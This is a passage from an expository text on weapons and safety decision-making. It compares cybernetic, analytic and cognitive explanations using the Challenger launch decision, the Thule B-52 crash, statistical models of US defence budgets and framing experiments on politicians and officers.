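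A cybernetic account would start with the word "continue", because scientists at Los Alamos had studied the Super since the war and Truman could approve the next step of an existing programme, much as the invented ministry deployed on schedule. Routine also determined who took part. The New York Review of Books describes how wartime habits of secrecy left the decision to the president, without any public debate. The cybernetic account explains the timing much less well. A Soviet test set off a fierce argument about a future danger, and officials acted while the test was still the only sign of that danger among the signals they monitored.

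### What case histories can establish

Historians are good at establishing the order of events. We know that the services objected to a joint aircraft before McNamara ordered it, that Truman approved production planning before anyone had a workable design, and that De Jong still expected the MLF a few weeks before Johnson gave it up. Sequences like these rule out many explanations. For example, a workable design cannot have been Truman's reason for approving production planning.

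Case histories also preserve the reasons people gave, which are important for telling the approaches apart. A table of decisions might record only that the Netherlands joined the MLF talks, but the minutes show that De Jong presented his ministry's objections and, at the same meeting, said that they came strictly from a defence point of view and that he was sensitive to the political case. He was weighing one goal against another, which a defence minister who fitted the cybernetic approach would not have done. Minutes need the same care as speeches, because ministers also speak in cabinet to persuade.

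A detailed record may also show which options never received serious attention. Fermi and Rabi suggested the pledge in writing in October 1949, but the recommendations that reached Truman in January did not include it. Statistical studies of the choices governments made would ordinarily miss this. Historians still have to be careful about concluding that an option was never considered. The Dutch cabinet minutes survive in full for the relevant discussions, but some of the attachments are missing, and an option may have come up in a corridor or a lost paper. Schilling published his account before the government declassified the advisory committee's report, which later scholars could use to check it.

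We cannot tell from these three cases how common any pattern is. They come from one country over about twenty years, and two of them concern nuclear weapons. Even if the cognitive approach explains the MLF better than the analytic one, most weapons decisions may not work like the MLF. Steinbruner himself claimed less in 2002, when he described the proposal as one episode in the long history that produced today's nuclear deployments.

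Authors can make the problem worse by choosing cases that suit their theory. The publisher's description of Steinbruner's book presents cybernetic theory as a natural explanation of decisions that are puzzling from a rational perspective. That is a good reason to study puzzling decisions, but they are a biased sample. Suppose governments make 80 percent of their weapons decisions analytically and 20 percent in some other way, and that 5 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second later look puzzling. A scholar who studies only the puzzling decisions will find that two-thirds were made non-analytically, although only a fifth of all decisions were.

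The choice of cases can also be biased toward the analytic approach. A scholar who believes in that approach could pick well-documented budget decisions, where analysts had to write down comparisons whether or not anyone used them. Knowing the outcome also distorts which cases scholars choose. The F-111 became a famous case because the Navy version failed, while few people have written books about how the Air Force came to buy the Phantom.

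It helps somewhat to choose a hard case, as Allison did with the Cuban missile crisis. Scholars can also test several explanations against the same record, as Janice Stein and Raymond Tanter did with Israel's choices in 1967, and state beforehand what they would expect to find if each were true. For the F-111, they would first state how heavy the aircraft would have to be for a secretary of defense who decided analytically to reject it, and then look up when McNamara saw the weight figures. To learn how often governments decide in each way, though, scholars have to list decisions without knowing how they turned out, and include the dull ones.

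## Accident inquiries at NASA and in the nuclear forces

An accident inquiry can question officials under oath, order laboratory tests and start from an undisputed failure, whereas historians of the MLF and the hydrogen bomb had to rely on the papers and memories officials left behind. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people aboard, President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes testimony from two managers who had listened to the same telephone conference the evening before the launch. Judson Lovingood thought the booster's manufacturer wanted a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Ordinary minutes would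 probably have recorded only one of these interpretations.

Inquiries rarely examine equally risky decisions that ended well. A year before the Challenger accident, NASA launched another shuttle in the coldest conditions of any launch until then, and hot gas got past the first seal in four of the booster joints. Because the crew returned safely, there was no presidential commission. Big Think raises the same problem about the years after Challenger. After launches resumed in 1988, NASA lost no more lives for nearly 15 years, but on only the second flight debris badly damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and the crew might easily have died. An inquiry into one disaster, like a case history, therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the same kind of decision turns out well.

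### Damage that became normal

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in Utah under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Workers assembled each booster by stacking segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of the shuttle's six "field joints" between segments, the second as a backup for the first.

In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly instead of closing, which loosened the O-rings' grip when they needed to seal. Thiokol did not expect serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but NASA flew with it. The Rogers Commission traced the events that followed in its inquiry into the Challenger accident.

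| When | What NASA and Thiokol found | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | Hot gas should never reach the O-rings | They expected no damage |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | They kept flying and did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | They accepted some erosion on future flights |
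| January 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring and heat had reached the second | They kept flying |
| April 1985 | At a nozzle joint, the first ring had failed and gas had eroded the second | Marshall's booster manager restricted launches, then waived the restriction six times in a row |

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it and concluded that they could tolerate it. The next safe flight seemed to confirm their analysis, so they came to expect that much damage. They then judged new damage against what they had already accepted, rather than against the original design, which had allowed none. In 1984, for example, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed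 in the laboratory. The process was hard to notice from inside because each step had an engineering justification.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked one of these arguments. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which it would fail. Feynman compared this with a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the engineers designed the beam not to crack at all.

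He also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Solid rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. The shuttle's 24 safe flights were weak evidence against the engineers' estimate, since a run that long has a 79 percent chance even if the risk is 1 in 100 per flight.

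Engineers disagreed among themselves as well as with managers. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. Feynman studied these engines although they had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, which partly corrects the usual bias of inquiries toward studying what failed. He found standards slipping there too. American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had come to count only a blade that broke right through.

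### The night before the launch

At 12:36 pm on 27 January, NASA called off that day's launch because of high crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. Forecasters then predicted overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon, and at 8:45 pm they told NASA their objections in a telephone conference.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold rubber would seal more slowly, and compared it to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage at 53°F had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when the others asked him to.

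Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, disputed the recommendation. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and at about 11 pm Thiokol recommended launching.

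The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument. Challenger took off the next morning with its booster joints at about 31°F, and one near the bottom of the right-hand booster leaked.

### What the records could have told them

"Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle" (1989), by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, examines what an analyst could have worked out from the earlier flights. Cherry reprints its introduction in *Challenger* to show the danger of plotting only part of the data. People at the conference had looked at the seven flights with damaged field joints, which took place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and had seen no clear pattern. They had left out the flights without damage because they thought these held no information about the effect of temperature.

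| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* applies the same method to the O-rings as an illustration. If *p* is the chance that gas erodes the first ring in a given field joint, and *t* is the temperature in Fahrenheit, the fitted equation is roughly:

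ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = 8.3 − 0.17*t*

This gives a 13 percent chance of erosion at 60°F and a 95 percent chance at 31°F. Erosion alone would not destroy a shuttle, so an analyst must also estimate the chances that gas gets past the first ring and that the second one fails. Dalal and his colleagues put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at no less than 13 percent at 31°F and no less than 2 percent at 60°F.

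If those minimum figures are about right, waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points. A manager comparing outcomes would have launched in the cold only if the delay was more than about a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and crew. A delay of a few days seems very unlikely to have been that bad.

The single figure makes the estimate look much more certain than it is. No shuttle had launched below 53°F, so the statisticians extended their curve 22 degrees beyond the data. In the National Academies' version, the chance of erosion at 31°F could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to almost 100 percent. The last step of the estimate depended on engineering judgement because no second ring had ever failed in flight.

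The statisticians also knew which part had failed and that cold was the main suspect. Before the accident, engineers had another plausible explanation for the damage. NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty protecting the rings. It found field-joint damage after one of the nine flights before it adopted the highest pressure and after six of the fifteen that followed. The National Academies' analysis found no significant effect of pressure once it took temperature into account, but before the accident someone would have had to think of checking this, and NASA was a poor place to suggest it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything".

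### Calculation, routine or belief

Vaughan rejected the explanation many people reach first, that managers understood the danger and gambled with the crew's lives to protect the schedule or a contract. She called this amoral calculation and rejected it because the managers had largely followed NASA's rules. NASA had also called off a launch that afternoon because of wind, so it could have postponed again, and a disaster would harm NASA and Thiokol far more than a delay. Hardy, moreover, refused to launch against Thiokol's advice. There is some evidence for the explanation, since the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer", and Mulloy admitted saying something about not being able to launch until April. Even if the managers did not knowingly gamble, pressure from a customer may have made some doubts easier to dismiss.

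NASA's rules explain much of what happened, because they set a limit for crosswinds but none for the temperature of the joints. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to report that the weather where ships would recover the boosters was outside a listed limit. He did not mention the long argument about the O-rings, because he thought his own level had resolved it and no launch rule was at stake. In the morning, an ice crew measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster, close to the joint that later failed. They did not report it, since no rule covered surface temperature. This very closely matches what the cybernetic approach predicts about signals that no procedure covers.

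Routine doesn't explain the reversal, though, because a contractor's refusal would normally have stopped the launch. For about two hours it looked as though this one would.

NASA originally listed the booster joint as having a backup seal. Marshall removed that description in December 1982, after tests showed that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, but managers kept believing in the backup. Glynn Lunney, who helped approve a waiver that let the shuttle keep flying, testified that he had expected two working seals in most cases. So when Boisjoly warned that the first ring might seal late, the managers could reassure themselves that the second would hold. This belief appears in the record years before the launch, so it was not an excuse they invented afterwards.

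Lund's testimony points to another belief, which he came to hold that evening, that Thiokol had to prove the rocket would fail. Normally a contractor had to prove that its rocket was ready. In an analytic decision, the burden of proof should not matter. Officials who did not know how the cold would affect the rocket would consider a wider range of risks and compare them with the disadvantages of waiting.

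Mulloy had some evidence for his position, since a ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, although not in an actual joint. This was a fair reason to question whether 53°F was exactly the right limit, but a much weaker reason to launch at 31°F the next morning. Mulloy seems to have conflated the two questions by treating the engineers' request as a permanent new rule that might ground the shuttle until spring.

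### Near misses with nuclear weapons

There has never been an accidental nuclear war for a commission to investigate, so anyone studying the safety of nuclear forces has to examine incidents that did not lead to one. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to study the Cuban missile crisis and other dangerous episodes in the American nuclear forces.

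One accident in the nuclear forces involved a radar station at Thule in Greenland, built to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. American commanders worried that a broken communications link might look like an attack on the station, so they kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby whose crew could report whether the base was still there. On 21 January 1968, foam cushions placed near a heating vent caught fire aboard the bomber. Smoke filled the cabin and the crew lost electrical power. Six of the seven men ejected and survived. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

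Engineers had designed the bombs to make a nuclear explosion in a crash extremely unlikely. If one had occurred at the base, however, the radar, the communications link and the bomber would all have gone silent, and separate sensors would have detected a nuclear blast. Commanders in the United States expected the same signs from a Soviet attack, so the bomber they had sent to prevent a false alarm could have caused a convincing one.

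Backup systems are less reassuring when one event can affect them all. Suppose each of two alarms gives a false warning on one day in 1,000. If they are independent, both will be wrong together on only one day in a million. If a single fault sets off both on one day in 10,000, they will be wrong together about a hundred times as often. Officers who assume the alarms are independent will then greatly overestimate how strongly one confirms the other.

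Sagan used such cases to judge between two theories of accidents. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in *Normal Accidents* (1984), holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly causes others. High reliability theory came from researchers who had studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credit this record to backups, constant training, other safety practices and leaders who put safety first. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists such practices, including learning from near misses and using simulations to imagine failures.

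Sagan mostly sided with Perrow, even though the American nuclear forces looked like a good case for high reliability theory, with plenty of money, strict discipline and no accidental detonation. *Limits of safety*, an abstract of his research, cites hidden connections between backups, tight coupling, and members' parochial interests, which limit what an organisation learns from its accidents. Challenger offers an example of such interests, since the commission complained that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems within their own centre.

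A high reliability theorist can reply that something must have worked, because every near miss stopped short of disaster. But each side can cite the same near miss as evidence, so a better test is what prevented the disaster. A near miss supports high reliability theory if a planned safeguard worked, but not if a bomber merely happened to crash on sea ice instead of on a radar station. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that high reliability research has limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One reason to agree is that an operation can be reliable without being safe. A bomber crew that never missed a patrol over Thule would have been perfectly reliable, but would have carried hydrogen bombs near the radar station every time.

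### When both sides take precautions

The Thule accident began inside one country's forces, but in the later preface to *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision*, Steinbruner warned of a war that two forces could start by reacting to each other's precautions. For example, a faulty radar reading might lead one side to disperse its bombers so that an attack could not destroy them on the ground. If the other side's procedures treated dispersal as a sign of war, its commanders would put more missiles on alert. That would convince the first side that its precaution had been wise, and it would take the next step. Leaders could interrupt the process if they had time to find out what had started it, but they would have very little time because the weapons can launch within minutes.

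The two countries' routines can add to the confusion. On 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States launched an Atlas missile from California on a test flight because the test was scheduled. The Soviet Union did not respond.

Steinbruner thought that cutting the number of warheads alone would not remove this danger, because how crews operate the remaining ones matters more as the numbers fall. He pointed out that China had long deterred attack with a much smaller force that it did not keep on alert. He also doubted that Russia could afford to run alert forces safely during its economic upheaval.

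Defenders of alert forces respond that a country that takes its missiles off alert may want to put them back on in a crisis, and that its rival could mistake this for preparation to attack. Whether taking missiles off alert makes war less likely therefore depends partly on how long it takes to restore the alert and on whether each side can see what the other is doing.

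## Statistical tests and experiments

A government may go decades without facing a choice like whether to build the hydrogen bomb, but it has to set a defence budget every year. Budget researchers can therefore study every decision in a period, including routine ones, instead of selecting cases. But they can learn very little from the figures about how anyone arrived at them.

### Defence budgets as yearly decisions

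Charles Ostrom modelled American defence spending as a chain of four decisions in *A Reactive Linkage Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policymaking Process* (1978). The armed services request money in response to the Soviet spending they anticipate. The president, Congress and the Department of Defense then each adjust the figure in turn. Ostrom tested the model on data from 1954 to 1973 and reported that it explained a large share of the variation in each decision. War, the president's party and hostile public opinion each affected only some of the four decisions.

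His doctoral student Robin Marra reports in *A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process* (1984) that, in Ostrom's results, Congress cut the president's request by slightly more than 3 percent on average. Democratic presidents cut the services' requests more deeply than Republican ones did, and hostile public opinion lowered both the services' requests and the sums Congress voted. This fits the idea that different offices watch different signals, but it would also fit four offices that each calculate how best to pursue its own aims.

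Marra kept the four steps and made the cybernetic assumptions explicit. In his model, each decision-maker starts from their own decision from the year before and changes it only in response to a few signals. Marra ranked these signals by how directly they threaten the decision-maker's survival. For a department, survival may only mean keeping its share of the budget.

| Order of attention | Signals |
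|---|---|
| First | American battle casualties in the previous year |
| Second | Changes in Soviet military spending, the balance of long-range missiles and bombers, international crises, expected growth in federal revenue, the expected deficit, and public opposition to military activity |
| Third | An unexplained change in the figure set by the previous decision-maker in the chain |

For each of the four decisions, the model is:

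*D*(this year) = *D*(last year) + β₁ × casualties + Σ β₂ × (second-order signals) + β₃ × cue + *e*

The β terms measure how strongly the decision-maker responds to each signal, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. If the services asked for more than their casualties and second-order signals predicted, Marra treated the excess as a cue to the president that something else was wrong.

Marra estimated the model in stages, using data for fiscal years 1947 to 1980. He first used casualties to explain as much of the yearly changes as possible. He then used the second-order signals to explain what was left, and the cue to explain what was left after that.

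The armed services and the president requested more money, and Congress voted more, when the missile balance moved in the Soviet Union's favour. All three also responded to crises that involved both superpowers. Each additional crisis in a year was associated with increases of about $3.6 billion in the services' requests, $1.7 billion in the president's and $1.4 billion in the sums Congress voted. Marra had predicted that the response would shrink at each stage, on the theory that each decision-maker shields the next from the outside world. But a service that expects cuts might also deliberately ask for more than it needs, which would produce the same pattern. The expected deficit had no detectable effect on any of the three.

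Most statistical studies before Marra's had concluded that the United States did not react to Soviet military spending, which is hard to reconcile with what defence secretaries told Congress every year. Marra's results suggest that those studies may have tested the wrong signal. In his model, changes in Soviet spending affected only the last step, the money the Department of Defense actually spent, although that step should have been the most sheltered from outside events. He suspected the data, because the available series contained later estimates of Soviet spending, while American officials could react only to what they believed at the time.

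### What a good fit is worth

Marra's model fits the budgets very well, but so would a much simpler one.

| Decision | Variation in the level explained by last year's figure alone | Variation in the level explained by the full model | Variation in the yearly change explained by the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services' request | 74% | 95% | 77% |
| President's recommendation | 90% | 98% | 84% |
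| Sums voted by Congress | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| Actual spending | 96% | 98% | 57% |

Last year's spending predicts most of this year's, even without any knowledge of politics. Any theory that includes last year's figure will therefore appear to predict well, and so will any theory that explains one steadily rising series by another. Marra concentrated on yearly changes because of this problem, as they provide a harder test. Ostrom had met a related difficulty in 1977, when he compared an arms-race model with an organisational one and could not distinguish between them.

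Marra also reported that his cybernetic model predicted yearly changes more accurately for all four decisions than an ordinary regression, which considers the signals together instead of in order. But his tables show that he measured the cybernetic model's predicted changes from the previous year's actual budget and the regression's from the previous year's predicted budget, so the regression's errors carried over from one year to the next. The results change if both start from the actual budget.

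| Typical error in billions of dollars | Cybernetic model | Regression, as Marra calculated it | Regression, starting from the actual budget | Assuming no change from last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services' request | 6.87 | 10.06 | 7.32 | 14.85 |
| President's recommendation | 3.86 | 4.84 | 3.28 | 10.22 |
| Sums voted by Congress | 2.26 | 3.33 | 2.23 | 10.04 |
| Actual spending | 4.10 | 4.44 | 3.25 | 7.05 |

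When the two models are compared on equal terms, the regression is more accurate for three of the four decisions, although the difference for Congress is tiny. Both models are much more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. But their predictions were not forecasts in the usual sense, because Marra predicted the budgets of 1950 to 1980 with equations he had fitted to the same years.

Marra acknowledged that the regression predicted the level of the budget better, but he preferred the cybernetic model because some of the regression's results were hard to believe. According to the regression, for example, Congress voted less money when American casualties rose. This is a reasonable ground for doubting the regression, but it does not show that officials attend to signals in order.

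The staged method can't show this either, because it assumes the order from the start. Casualties and public opposition both rose during the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Marra put casualties first, so they got the credit for everything the two signals could explain equally well, which would have gone to public opinion if he had put that first. A fair test of the ranking would compare several orders to check whether Marra's order predicts later budgets best.

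A more basic problem is that Marra's equation leaves out the tolerable range, within which a cybernetic official would do nothing. In the equation, the fourth crisis of the year adds as much money as the first, and a small rise in casualties has a small effect. An analytic government might well respond in the same proportional way. Marra showed that a short list of signals can largely account for the budget, but he did not test whether officials act only when those signals leave the tolerable range.

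### A planner who changes slowly on purpose

Even a government that calculates everything may change its budget slowly, because sudden changes are expensive. It takes time to train crews and build shipyards, and closing them early wastes money. Suppose a planner wants to keep the budget *B* close to an ideal level *B*\* but also dislikes large changes from last year's budget, *B*₀. The planner chooses *B* to minimise:

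*a*(*B* − *B*\*)² + *c*(*B* − *B*₀)²

Here *a* is the importance of reaching the ideal and *c* is the cost of adjustment. The best choice is:

*B* = *B*₀ + [*a* ÷ (*a* + *c*)] × (*B*\* − *B*₀)

If *c* is three times *a*, the planner closes a quarter of the gap each year. When a new threat raises the ideal budget from 100 to 140, the planner spends 110 in the first year, 117.5 in the second and about 123 in the third. A researcher who saw only these figures would find that last year's budget closely predicted this year's and might conclude that the planner was following a routine.

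In Marra's figures for fiscal year 1952, after the Korean War had begun, the services' request rose from $21.3 billion to $81.5 billion, and the sums Congress voted rose from $12.0 billion to $55.0 billion. Actual spending rose from $19.6 billion to $38.7 billion, and reached only $43.4 billion the year after. Adjustment costs (the expense of sudden change) therefore seem to have slowed spending much more than decisions. Officials could quadruple a budget in one year when they were alarmed enough, so adjustment costs cannot be the only reason they changed budgets so little in calmer years.

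A stable budget in calmer years doesn't show that a government was cybernetic, meaning that it reacted to feedback from the signals it monitored, since an analytic government would also leave its budget alone if nothing important had changed. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a case where a credible warning arrived before any monitored signal moved. An analytic planner with high adjustment costs should start spending at the warning, because catching up later takes so long, while an office working by feedback would wait for a signal to move.

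### Presidents and military force

In *The President and the Political Use of Force*, Ostrom and Job (1986) applied the cybernetic approach to a single person, the American president. They wanted to explain when presidents use the armed forces to influence another country without going to war, for example by sending a carrier to its coast. They took their data from Blechman and Kaplan's *Force Without War* and covered 1949 to 1976 quarter by quarter.

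According to Ostrom and Job, a president cannot study the whole state of the world every few months, so he relies on a simple decision rule and a small, fairly stable set of signals. Redd and Mintz explain that these signals correspond to three parts of his job. As commander in chief he watches international tension, as chief executive he watches conditions at home, and as a political leader he watches his own standing. He notices only rough differences in each. Ostrom and Job found that all three kinds of signal affected the chance that he would use force, and that domestic and political conditions had more influence than international ones.

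*Presidential Uses of Force During the Cold War* contradicts this ranking. It found that international conditions had a larger effect than the president's approval rating or the economy, after correcting for three problems in Ostrom and Job's analysis. Ostrom and Job recorded only whether a president had used force in a period, so three uses counted the same as one. They also left out minor uses and did not allow for rivalry, which can make one use of force lead to another.

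Another difficulty is that presidents can respond only to the crises that occur. Suppose a president sends forces in half of all crises, whatever the state of the economy. If six crises happen to occur in a year of recession and two in a year of growth, he will send forces three times during the recession and once during the growth year. A researcher who counts only the uses of force may conclude that he was trying to distract voters from the recession. *Modeling International Crises and the Political Use of Military Force* takes account of when crises arise and concludes that earlier researchers may have made this mistake.

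*Presidential Decision Making and the Political Use of Military Force* (Meernik 1991) tested a model on 412 international crises in which a president could be assumed to have considered force. The model combined the cybernetic and cognitive approaches. It assumed that presidents watch a few things that bear on their survival, such as their credibility at home and abroad, the danger of war with the Soviet Union, and whether an operation is feasible. It correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of their choices.

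The 80 percent figure means little unless we know how often a simple guess would be right. Guessing the same answer every time would be right 50 percent of the time if presidents had used force in half of the crises, and 75 percent of the time if they had used it in three-quarters of them, so 80 percent would be a large improvement only in the first case. In either case, a president who carefully compared outcomes would also consider his credibility, the danger of a wider war and the chance that the operation would work. Meernik's results are therefore good evidence of what presidents care about, but much weaker evidence of whether they weigh these concerns against each other or simply react to them.

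### The same choice in two frames

Experimenters can change one thing about a decision and hold everything else constant, which historians and statisticians cannot do. In the best-known framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble that had a one in three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. In this group, 72 percent chose to save the 200 for certain.

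A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would certainly die. Under the other, there was a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 percent took the gamble. An analytic decision-maker might prefer either option, but should prefer the same one in both versions. Prospect theory predicts the reversal, since the first description makes the outcomes look like gains and the second like losses.

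The psychologist David Mandel (2014) suggested, more charitably, that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions do not describe the same programme. The effect disappeared in his experiments when he added "exactly". Other researchers have found an effect even with unambiguous wording, so his explanation probably accounts for only some of it.

The basic result of the 1981 framing experiment is easy to reproduce. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated it in a project with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups and found the effect again, but only a little over half as large as in the original. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the choices behind the 1979 version of prospect theory with 4,098 people in 19 countries. Twelve of the theory's 13 predicted contrasts replicated, though some were weaker. Framing therefore does affect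 choices, but the 1981 percentages are a poor basis for estimating how many ministers would change their minds.

In real decisions, nobody assigns the frame at random. Redd and Mintz describe Barbara Farnham's study of President Franklin Roosevelt during the Munich crisis of 1938, when Germany was threatening Czechoslovakia. Roosevelt was at first reluctant to get involved, but he became so anxious to prevent a war that he accepted risks he had earlier rejected, although the situation had hardly changed from the American point of view. Farnham argued that he had begun to see war as a loss. This fits the experiments well, but Farnham had to infer the frame from Roosevelt's behaviour and papers, whereas Tversky and Kahneman wrote the frames used in their experiments.

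### Politicians, officers and ordinary people

Results from students and online volunteers may not apply to ministers. People who reach high office may be more careful, and they have more practice at making difficult choices.

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave the same kinds of decision task to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to people who were not politicians. The politicians were at least as prone to the usual errors. Framing strongly affected the risks they would take. They were more inclined than the non-politicians to keep a policy simply because it was described as the existing one, and more willing to continue a failing project because of what it had already cost. This last result is the most relevant to weapons programmes, where a lot of money has usually been spent already and somebody's reputation is at stake.

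Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and the public. He compared the two groups' responses to 162 experimental treatments and concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the differences between them. Mintz, Redd and Arnold Vedlitz (2006), however, gave a counterterrorism problem to students and to military officers, and the two groups decided differently enough that the researchers doubted whether students could stand in for officers.

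These findings need not contradict each other. Suppose 30 percent of students choose force when a crisis is described in terms of gains and 50 percent do when it is described in terms of losses, while the figures for officers are 50 and 70 percent. A study of students would greatly underestimate how often officers choose force, but it would correctly estimate the effect of the description, which is 20 percentage points in both groups. Experiments on volunteers can therefore measure the effect of framing fairly well even if they poorly predict what officials will actually choose.

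Officials also have information that experiments normally leave out. A weapons engineer reading about an imaginary stress test knows no more about the test rig than a student does, but with a real test at the ministry, he might know that the rig had been unreliable for months.

### Recording what officers look at

Most experiments record only the final choice, but two very different ways of thinking may lead to the same choice. Mintz, Nehemia Geva, Redd and Amy Carnes (1997) therefore recorded the steps leading up to it. They gave senior American Air Force officers a national security problem on a computer. The screen showed a table with the alternatives along one side and considerations, such as the military and political consequences, along the other. The officers had to open a cell to see what it contained, and the computer recorded which cells they opened and in what order.

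An officer who reads everything about one alternative before going on to the next is searching by alternative. An officer who compares all the alternatives on one consideration first is searching by dimension. Researchers often summarise the search with an index:

(moves within an alternative − moves within a dimension) ÷ (total of both)

The index runs from −1 for a search entirely by dimension to +1 for one entirely by alternative. An officer who makes 12 moves within a dimension and 4 within an alternative scores −0.5.

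The experiment compared officers who saw all the alternatives at the start with officers who received a new one partway through. The officers used a mixture of strategies, and the new alternative changed both how they searched and what they chose. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that officials use a single procedure for every problem, and they supported Mintz's two-stage theory. They also matter for real programmes, where someone may propose a new option long after the first meeting.

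The record of which cells someone opened helps to separate the approaches better than the final choice can. Under the analytic approach, we would expect the invented ministry's minister to open the stress-test result on such a board and compare it with the consequences of delay. Under the cybernetic approach, she might never open it. Under the cognitive approach, she might open it, dislike it and look for a cell that gave her a reason to ignore it. But the computer can't show how she interpreted the result, so researchers would have to ask her to estimate the risk before and after reading it.

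The board also lists the alternatives and the relevant considerations and organizes the information, which is much of an analyst's work. In a real ministry, the stress-test report may be in another department's files, and much of the difficulty is knowing that it exists.

### Do groups correct individuals?

Weapons decisions usually involve committees, whose members might catch each other's mistakes. Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne (2022) tested whether this happens with three large experiments in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*. They studied the tendencies to gamble to avoid losses, to see a rival's harmful act as deliberate, and to think less of a proposal because the rival made it. Participants made decisions alone or in small groups. In some groups, a leader decided after hearing the others, while in other groups the members decided together.

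Neither deciding in groups nor making those groups more diverse significantly reduced the biases. This is probably because discussion corrects a mistake only if someone in the group doesn't share it. If everyone interprets the description of a crisis as a loss, a group of five can choose the gamble as readily as one person would.

These results weaken the objection that the effects of individual psychology must cancel out inside a government. They do not settle what happens in a well-run ministry, because the groups were temporary and their members had no separate departments to represent. In a ministry, a safety director's job is to raise objections, and she has her own staff and may know something the minister doesn't. The experiments also could not test the cybernetic idea of dividing a problem between offices, where the danger is that the people with the relevant facts never meet.

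### Minutes in a laboratory and years in a programme

A twenty-minute experiment leaves out most of what happens in a ten-year programme. Participants risk very little, rarely have staff to advise them and do not have to defend the decision to a legislature. They usually make only one choice, whereas officials make a series of choices, each of which changes the cost of the next.

The extra time could make officials' decisions better or worse. A minister may see the same budget estimate framed as a loss in January and as a saving in March, and an auditor may ask why she changed her mind. With quick and clear feedback, she could learn not to be swayed by the framing. But a new weapon may give no clear feedback for years, and in the meantime she will have spent more money and promised more people that it will work. There is little reason to expect politicians who are reluctant to abandon an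 imaginary project to find it easier to abandon a real one.

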